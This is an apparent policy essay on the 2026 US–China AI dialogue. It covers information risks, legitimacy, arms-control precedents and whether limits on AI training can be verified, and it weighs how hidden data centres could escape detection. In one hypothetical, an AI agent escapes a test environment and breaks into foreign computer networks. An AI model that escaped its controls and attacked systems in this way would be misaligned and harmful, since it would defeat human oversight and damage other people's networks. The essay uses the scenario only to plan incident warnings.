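| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
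| Infrastructure | Shared computing power, software for running tests | Misuse of the computing power; tampering with the software | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's abilities and safety | Disclosure of elicitation techniques and of security secrets | More challenging |

The paper does not rank the areas within each pair, and it leaves the benefits of cooperation to later work. Its good rating for verification applies to research on methods. Inspectors who use those methods inside a data centre may also see its security systems, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

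The subjects most worth discussing are often those where talks could reveal the most sensitive information. Bessent expected the two sides in the AI Dialogue to compare their methods for testing models, which carries this risk. The former officials and safety experts in Kimmel's poll also gave chemical, biological and nuclear threats some of the highest combined ratings for value and feasibility, and test details are most sensitive in those areas.

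Officials can limit what they give away by choosing what to say about a test. They could explain who runs it, at what stage, and what result would delay a release, while withholding the questions and the elicitation techniques. They could also work on making tests more reliable in general, for example by finding ways to tell whether a test's answers were in a model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues think research on the basic science of testing is unlikely to reveal much about current systems.

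### An incident notice at three levels of detail

Suppose an AI agent at an American company escapes from a test environment and starts breaking into computers in China. Washington decides to warn Beijing, and it could send any of three notices.

| Notice | Contents | How it would help Beijing | What Beijing would learn about the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | An AI system in the United States has entered Chinese networks by accident, and its operators are trying to stop it | Staff can go on alert | An incident has happened and Washington knows about it |
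| Practical | Also the start time, the type of system, the network addresses it is using and how to block them | Engineers can block the traffic and compare the notice with their own records | How long the operators took to notice, and roughly what went wrong |
| Full | Also the model's name, the flaw that let it escape, its activity logs and any skills that surprised its developers | Chinese laboratories can look for the same flaw | A weakness to exploit until the company fixes it, and the abilities of a possibly unreleased model |

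The brief notice reveals almost nothing, but it doesn't reassure anyone, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same words. The practical notice is more convincing because Beijing can test it by blocking the addresses it lists. If the traffic then stops, the warning was at least partly true. Even this would not be proof, because an attacker could give up a few addresses to make a false warning believable.

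The full notice reveals too much to send on the first day. It becomes less useful to an attacker once the company has repaired the flaw, so Washington could send the practical notice at once and some of the remaining details weeks later. Details about the model's abilities would stay sensitive for longer. The brief notice might be enough for a minor incident, and in a real emergency a government might have to accept the risks of sending the full one. Officials would find it easier to agree on these levels of detail in advance than during the incident.

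### What each side could learn

Talks can also reveal information about the other side. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In her view, a country that refuses to talk also cuts itself off from understanding the other side's vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them.

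According to Johnston and colleagues, American scientists came home from laboratory visits in the 1980s with a technical picture of China's nuclear programme and knew who its leading figures were, just as a new generation unknown in Washington was taking over. Because China publishes less about its government and laboratories than the United States does, an American delegate may learn more from an ordinary conversation than a Chinese delegate would. But American companies are ahead in AI, so their secrets are worth more. Nobody can say in general which side would gain more, and both may learn very little if delegates stick to prepared statements.

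Senator Blumenthal told Semafor he feared intellectual property theft. That seems unlikely in a meeting between officials, since a Treasury secretary does not know how to train a frontier model and does not have a copy of one. The risk is real if company scientists attend, or if the two sides need access to models for joint testing. Governments can hold talks without granting such access. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, The New York Times reported, but Trump and Xi still agreed to a dialogue.

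Beijing has the same worry about Washington. A truthful account of how a Chinese company trained a model could reveal how many restricted chips the company has and where they came from, and Washington could use that to tighten its export controls. An incident report could point American hackers to a weakness. Kimmel notes that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control normally requires. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would not calm those fears, especially coming from a former export control official.

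The more American officials defend the talks at home as a way to gather intelligence, the more reason Beijing has to send people who know nothing. Each side could more safely begin by explaining something it has already published, such as a testing procedure, and answering questions about it. Neither would give away much, and both could find out whether the other's delegates are able and allowed to discuss the details.

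## Whether talks lend legitimacy to the other side

A meeting that gives away no secrets could still help Beijing if others took it as approval. Critics fear that an American president who discusses AI with Xi makes China's way of governing the technology look respectable. This charge holds only if Washington does something that counts as recognition, an audience notices, and whatever Washington recognises benefits, for example because a foreign government copies it.

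The charge that talks legitimise China could also mean two things. One is that by talking, the US recognises China as an equal power and accepts that nobody can settle the large questions about AI without it. The other is that the US endorses China's way of governing AI, treating content control, state surveillance and a strong emphasis on state sovereignty as a reasonable way to run the technology. A government can recognise China as an equal power without endorsing how it governs AI.

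### What China's model contains

China has set out its model of AI governance for foreign audiences in two main documents. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at a forum for countries in Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative calls for a people-centred approach, AI for good, testing matched to a system's level of risk, and a larger voice for developing countries. It states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and calls on companies that sell AI abroad to respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It also opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls.

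The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points and is more practical. Its principles again include respect for sovereignty, but most of the plan concerns data centres, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. It also proposes sharing information about threats and treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

Neither document recommends censorship or surveillance, though both are part of China's domestic law and practice. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that incites people to subvert the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Chinese police also use facial recognition widely, most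 notoriously in Xinjiang.

The international documents protect Chinese censorship without promoting it, because if every country may govern AI according to its own social system, outsiders have no grounds to object. Beijing therefore mostly argues abroad that each government should be left to set its own rules. Critics looking for harm have reason to watch for governments that adopt this argument, as well as the rarer ones that copy China's content rules.

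### How Beijing presents the talks

Chinese officials have used the 2026 talks to claim equal standing from the start. When confirming the planned dialogue in May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the two countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Xi told Trump at the White House that "both major countries in AI" should draw on their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also asked for a people-centred approach and AI for good, two phrases from the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Xinhua also ran the AI remarks as a separate story, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

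Four days later, Guo tied the talks to China's wider programme. He called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all", and in the same answer asked for a central UN role and a "fairer and more equitable" system of governance (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi said the international community had welcomed the new US–China relationship, though Xinhua did not name any country that had.

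According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators also said, less politely, that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

All this supports the part of the charge about equal standing. Bessent said the AI Dialogue would show how two great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, in remarks carried by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Berkowitz also read the September agreement as an American acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. There was a large audience in China, too. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng describes a clip of Trump looking out of his car window, which some Chinese internet users took as a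 sign of how safe he felt in China. This is good publicity for the Chinese government, but it has little to do with AI rules.

There is much less evidence that the talks help China's governance model. The phrases Xi repeated are the least distinctive part of the model. The European Union also calls for human-centric AI, and a UN agency has run a summit called AI for Good since 2017. Meanwhile, American officials were publicly rejecting much of the rest. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while in Shenzhen, where Xi repeated his call for human control.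 A foreign official who followed these exchanges would struggle to conclude that Washington had accepted Chinese rules.

Beijing may have gained from the contrast between Xi's words on human control and Trump's rejection of shared rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that Xi's words closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, which let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. But this advantage came from Trump's rejection at least as much as from the meeting, since Xi could have made the same speech elsewhere if Trump had refused to see him.

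### The Bletchley invitation

Britain debated this question in 2023, when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control. Sunak defended the invitation, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. His government then limited China's role. A Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the opening day, but China was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models.

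Wu did use the platform to tell the meeting that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their size, a line taken almost directly from the Initiative that Xi had announced two weeks earlier. So the meeting gave China recognition, and ministers and company heads heard its message.

Any gain for the Chinese model is harder to find. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) notes that both countries signed the summit's declaration. The declaration lists the protection of human rights among the issues to address and contains nothing on content control, so on paper China moved further towards the other signatories' language than they did towards China's. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministerial statement.

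The best evidence that talks lend China legitimacy is the support its AI resolution won at the UN, but governments could back that resolution without approving of Chinese censorship. The General Assembly adopted it in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors, and it was popular because it offered to help developing countries build AI capacity. An American resolution on safe AI had attracted more than 120 co-sponsors that March, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus.

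Bletchley is a weak test, though, because nobody appears to have surveyed officials about Chinese rules before and after the summit, and an invitation from London to a vice minister is a much smaller honour than a state visit to Washington.

### Why recognition may not spread the model

The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union for decades while openly disapproving of it. When President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva to discuss nuclear missiles. This history shows that talks need not imply approval. It is weaker evidence against the claim that talks give the other side equal standing, because the negotiations did give Soviet leaders that standing, which they valued highly.

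Refusing to talk could also help Beijing, which already tells developing countries that a few rich states want to keep AI for themselves and could easily cite an American boycott as evidence. A Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July 2026 has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned at the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Chinese state media have claimed that Washington sought talks out of fear, which suggests that Beijing would present either choice in a way that flatters China.

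Third states also have their own reasons for choosing an AI model, and most have little to do with which governments meet. Price and availability matter a great deal. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to fight off a cyberattack, but the models' safeguards interfered. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. Surveillance technology spread well before the AI talks began. In 2019 Steven Feldstein, then at the Carnegie Endowment, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with such technology from American ones.

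Chinese AI models can also spread the government's content controls. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Someone who downloads such a model because it is cheap may get those narratives too. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration expressed concern about Chinese influence in international standards bodies, including attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition. Those bodies and the market for models seem more important places to compete over governance than a closed meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng.

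Talks could still have a small effect. A government that already wants to censor AI might find it convenient to point out that Washington treats China as a partner, but it would probably have censored AI anyway.

### The same worry in Beijing

China could ask whether attending the talks lends legitimacy to the United States. If Chinese officials discuss safety while American chip controls remain in force, others may conclude that Beijing has accepted the controls, or accepted American leadership in AI. Washington has given China some reason to worry. On the morning of the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) sets this post beside the Chinese readout, in which Xi asked for joint action against misuse. The White House also claimed that Xi had agreed to use Trump's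 name for the technology.

The three-part test gives much the same result for the legitimacy that talks might lend the United States. By attending, China may recognise American power, but it has done little to legitimise the chip controls, since Chinese officials keep using the talks to oppose them. In Geneva in 2024, they pressed the Americans to reverse the limits and proposed joint research projects instead, China-US Focus reports. In September 2026, Xi's main requests included looser controls.

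Beijing's larger risk is with its partners in the developing world. If it negotiated safety rules with Washington that kept the best models out of their reach, Pakistan's complaint would apply to China too. That may be one reason Guo, in a single answer, both praised the AI Dialogue and asked for a central UN role.

### Level, wording and timing

Governments can make a meeting look more or less like an endorsement, and much depends on their wording, as the September 2026 texts show. The White House announced the AI Dialogue in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage that established it. Beijing's version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

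| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement on the term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
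| Rights, sovereignty or content control | Not mentioned in the passage on the Dialogue | Not mentioned in the item on the Dialogue |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft and then changed the name. Trump says he changed it because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Guo kept the old name two days later, when he spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Either Xi never agreed to the change, or he agreed to let Americans use the new name without adopting it himself. The disagreement did no visible harm, and because the texts were separate, neither government had to endorse the other's wording.

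When the two governments publish separate texts, each can say what it likes about the other. In Xinhua's account of the White House talks, Trump said the two countries should "strengthen cooperation" on AI, which sounds very different from his post that morning. Beijing also published its account more than a day before the White House fact sheet, and until then journalists had no other official summary of the closed meeting. A joint text would prevent this, but both governments would be responsible for every phrase in it. For the AI Dialogue, separate texts published on the same day seem better.

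Adopting the other side's slogans is riskier than choosing a name for a dialogue, because slogans can commit a government to a meaning it did not intend. In 1972 President Richard Nixon signed a statement of principles with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that included the Soviet phrase "peaceful coexistence", and Moscow presented it as American acceptance of parity. In 2013 the Obama administration took up Xi's "new model" of relations between major powers, then dropped it as officials grew wary of what Beijing meant by it. In May 2026 Xi asked Trump whether the two countries could build a "new paradigm of major-country relations", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

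The two governments settled on the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi's definition in September was far broader, covering cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and promises of peace. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out after the May summit that the two governments defined the phrase differently. China may also have borrowed some wording from the White House. The Chinese list bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the White House describes what Trump wants as "fair and reciprocal".

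The level of the officials matters because it determines how much attention the talks attract. Engineers comparing test methods draw almost none of the press coverage that a meeting between two presidents does. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw the working groups as the important result of a summit without major breakthroughs, and those groups can meet without ceremony or press photographs.

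Human rights are the easiest omission to correct. They are missing from Xinhua's account of the September talks and from both governments' announcements of the AI Dialogue. The United States could, without China's consent, include a sentence in its own readout opposing the use of AI for censorship and mass surveillance, though Beijing might respond with a sentence about chip controls. Getting human rights into a joint text would be harder, but China did accept a mention of them at Bletchley. When the United States and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act with the Soviet bloc in 1975, critics called it a gift to Moscow because it accepted the borders of Eastern Europe. But it also committed the Soviet government to respect human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague spent years citing it against their governments.

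## How far to rely on the other side's pledges

A pledge from a rival creates two dangers. The rival may cheat, or the government that receives the pledge may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. A government that keeps all its precautions loses little if the rival cheats. Dropping them can do harm even if the rival is honest, because they may also have guarded against accidents and criminal gangs.

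### The argument for talking without signing

In a May 2026 commentary, R Street welcomes talks with China but opposes signing anything. It argues that dialogues between great powers tend to drift into binding limits, which put the party that honours them at a disadvantage to the one that doesn't. R Street expects cheating on AI limits to be easy and hard to detect, so it wants the United States to discuss shared concerns and set up crisis channels, but to refuse any enforceable limit on its AI companies.

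Some strong supporters of talks want something similar. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms-control-style deal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are more hostile than R Street. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies comply. The first reason is plausible whether or not China intends to cheat, since a country that is behind gains when everyone slows down. Their evidence for the second is China's conduct under trade agreements and analogies with Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union, none of which directly shows what Beijing plans for AI.

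R Street's own evidence is two historical cases, one of open withdrawal and one of secret cheating.

### Japan and the naval treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Japan accepted a tonnage limit 60% as large as America's or Britain's. R Street writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, leaving the others with navies designed around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

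The dates weaken this account. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so the treaty's limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. The United States began building the battleship North Carolina in October 1937, a week before Japan began the Yamato, and finished it eight months sooner. Congress also did more than the treaty to keep the American navy small. For more than a decade it did not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed, and it authorised building up to the limits only in March 1934.

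The treaty had drawbacks. It stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Japan built some cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. But it held back Japan too, whose chief delegate in 1922 thought his country could not afford a race against American industry. The historian Richard Dean Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, observes that before the nuclear age, negotiations over weapons centred on the underlying political disputes. That fits Japan, which left the treaty as its conquests in China were setting it against the other signatories.

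The main lesson for AI is that a country would have less time to respond if the other side withdrew. A battleship took about four years to build, so a country could respond to an open withdrawal from a naval agreement before the other side's new ships were ready. A company can train a model in months. This difference is worrying for any agreement that made American companies break up their research teams or leave data centres unbuilt. It matters little for a promise to report incidents, because keeping that promise doesn't reduce a country's capacity.

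### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

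R Street is right that the Soviet Union cheated, and this is the stronger of its two cases. But it exaggerates in saying that the compliant parties never saw the cheating coming, since Washington publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them, so the convention did not disarm the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. If so, some of the cheating came from a false belief that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections might have corrected that belief.

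Whether AI resembles this case depends on what a treaty would limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places frontier AI between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial plant, but it can do both permitted and forbidden work.

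### When cheating pays

The two cases suggest a simple condition. Let *d* be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time to respond, *L* the loss to the cheat if caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. A state that weighs only these things keeps its pledge if

*d* × *L* > *G*

If a side would gain 10 by breaking a pledge and lose 30 if caught, the chance of detection, *d*, must be above one in three to deter it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts international nuclear inspectors' target for detecting significant diversions of material at about 90%. With the same loss, a 90% chance of detection would deter any violation that gained less than 27.

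The condition assumes that a government that cheats keeps its gain even when caught. If it is caught early enough to lose the gain, as when it has to shut down a half-finished project, the required chance of detection falls to *G*/(*G* + *L*), or one in four with the same numbers.

It also assumes that someone punishes the cheater. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, warned more than half a century ago that "detecting violations is not enough", because the consequences are what count. Michaela Dodge quotes him in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the record of a National Institute for Public Policy symposium. If the other side punishes only half of the breaches it detects, the expected loss from being caught falls from 30 to 15, and the chance of detection must exceed two in three to deter cheating. If it punishes only one in three, even certain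 detection is not enough.

At the same symposium, Susan Koch, a former White House arms control official, described four violations: by Germany after the First World War, by the Soviet Union with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, by Iraq and by North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well, when Moscow admitted the breach and dismantled enough of the radar to disable it. The other treaty powers knew Germany was rearming but did not act, which shows that a violation can be detected and still go unpunished. Koch chose cases in which a state had cheated, so they cannot show how often states cheat.

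### Three AI pledges

The table applies the condition to three possible US–China pledges. The gains are invented, and the loss if caught is 30 in every row.

| Pledge | Gain from cheating | Detection must exceed | Likely chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | 1 | 3% | Close to zero |
| Incident notification | 5 | 17% | High if the harm crosses the border, low if it does not |
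| Limit on training large models | 24 | 80% | Depends on the size of the hidden site |

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance is almost impossible to check, because nobody outside a country's command system can see what its software is allowed to do. But leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves, even without a pledge. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders, since it might want a system that retaliates without them. The pledge is worth having as a shared norm, but neither side should change its nuclear plans because of it.

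The broader understanding of November 2026 on military operations is weaker. A military that lets AI act without waiting for a human may gain speed in battle, so *G* is larger. Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the understanding, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Without a definition of a "major" operation or of human involvement, a government could automate a good deal and still claim to be keeping its word.

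Incident notification is more promising. A government that hides a runaway system attacking foreign computers has a fair chance of being exposed, because the victims can investigate. Exposure would make its later warnings less believable. Governments would still be tempted to delay, though, and a warning a week late may be useless. An incident that stays inside a laboratory is much easier to hide.

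The incident channel also lacks the rules needed to recognise a breach. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government could also unintentionally fail to send a warning, because nobody had told the responsible official about the incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has many interested agencies but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

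A training limit is the hardest of the three to rely on. If a government expects the largest models to bring a lasting military or economic lead, *G* may exceed 30, and then no probability of detection is high enough unless detection also stops the project. Daley likewise argues that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to prevent it.

### Can anyone check a training limit?

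R Street claims that a compliant AI research programme is "indistinguishable" from one that violates a treaty, and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Dodge and Hochberg agree, noting that the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. Recent studies support this view for small projects and for AI research itself, but not for the largest training runs.

The nearest equivalent of tonnage is computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They found six largely independent methods:

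- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three methods need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The three technical methods could be more exact, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

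The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from 2025, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, they would install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. The report predicts technical and political barriers to verifying some other AI activities.

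Hidden sites are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders stop noticing it. Satellite images can reveal a site with computing power equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site equivalent to 1,000 chips has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a shipping container. An image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip size, but missed all four smaller ones.

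How much this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the limit at 10²⁴. Two others set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The time needed to break each limit can be calculated by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

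| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No distinctive sign | 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 29 days | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

Stricter limits make it harder to be sure that others are complying. To break the looser limit within a year, a state would need a site so large that it would be difficult to hide, but it could break the strict limit in a month from an ordinary-looking building.

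Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state working hard at concealment could hide even large sites, of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. A cheat could also spread the work over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the American research institute MIRI, concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, but MIRI is also promoting an international agreement that depends on catching one.

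Research is harder to monitor than training because a better method may exist only in a few people's heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects, but they are far from a working system. Better methods also let developers get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on training constrains them less over time. Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities without a new training run when its users give it more computing power to reason with.

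People in the industry agree that the tools are unfinished. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build them (Nolan, 2026). They said that the means to slow automated AI research did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

R Street's advice is therefore sound for a training limit signed today, though its reason is too sweeping. The advice would become weaker if governments paid for the missing technology and tested it together, but they would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, and Daley stresses that neither came from a scientist. The fear that inspectors would spy made those judgements harder. The treaty signed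 that year did not ban underground tests.

### How the two countries have kept their word

China's record of keeping its pledges is mixed. It kept its dated promises in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue and changed its drug laws as it had said it would, but Dodge and Hochberg write that it has a consistent history of avoiding the obligations in its trade agreements. Two statements from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015 are more useful for judging a security pledge.

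In 2015, standing beside President Barack Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it was building on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. In May 2018 the Pentagon said it had strong evidence that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there. Beijing replied that it was entitled to put defensive equipment on its own territory and that American patrols were the real militarisation. Xi had stated an intention, not signed a commitment, and had not defined "militarisation". But most listeners at the time would not have expected missiles, so it is fair to count the episode against China.

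The cyber agreement reached during the same visit is harder to judge. Both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but it said the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some analysts also suspected that more skilful groups had taken over the hacking. In late 2018 American officials accused Beijing of breaking the agreement, which Beijing denied.

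The agreement may still have reduced theft for a time. Before Xi's visit, American officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions, so China stood to lose something if caught. Any reduction therefore fits the compliance condition better than the idea that a promise alone changed China's behaviour.

When the United States has abandoned its pledges, it has usually done so openly. In 2018 Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear limits. Critics such as Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state, consider the deal one-sided. That may have been a good reason not to sign it, but it doesn't reassure other countries considering an agreement with the United States. The United States also left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.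 AI policy has changed just as abruptly. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect.

A new president could withdraw the United States from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement without asking Congress because no president had submitted either to the Senate as a treaty. The AI Dialogue is even less formal, resting on a pair of separate announcements. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to doubt that an American promise on AI will outlast the president who made it.

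The two governments have different reasons for caution. Washington has to worry that China will hide breaches or interpret loosely defined terms to suit itself, so it should ask for written definitions, with examples, of terms such as "serious incident". Beijing has to worry that the next US election will produce a president who might withdraw. Better inspection would not help with that, because a withdrawal would be public. Both would do better with pledges that are useful from the first month and leave neither side exposed if the other drops out.

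### Does a pledge make its holder complacent?

The fear that agreements make a country careless is much older than AI. Americans who debated arms control called it "lulling". When the Senate considered the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned of "a euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance. The Chiefs recommended safeguards, the Senate insisted on them, and the United States then conducted more than 700 underground tests, as the arms control analyst Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014).

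Sean Lynn-Jones examined the question in a chapter on the "lulling and stimulating effects" of arms control in *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987). "Stimulating" refers to the possibility that an agreement makes a country arm more, as happened after 1963. The book's reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* asked whether agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and answered that the book's evidence pointed to "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the study, so its sponsor had an interest in that answer. The tests after 1963 also do not prove that Taylor was wrong to worry, because his warning helped to produce the safeguards.

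Dodge argues that a government with a political stake in a treaty finds it hard to admit that the other side is breaking it, and may avoid strong penalties for fear of losing what is left of the agreement. For the AI Dialogue, this is a more plausible danger than that the public will stop worrying about China, because Bessent presents the Dialogue as an achievement and would have to help decide whether to accuse Beijing of misusing it.

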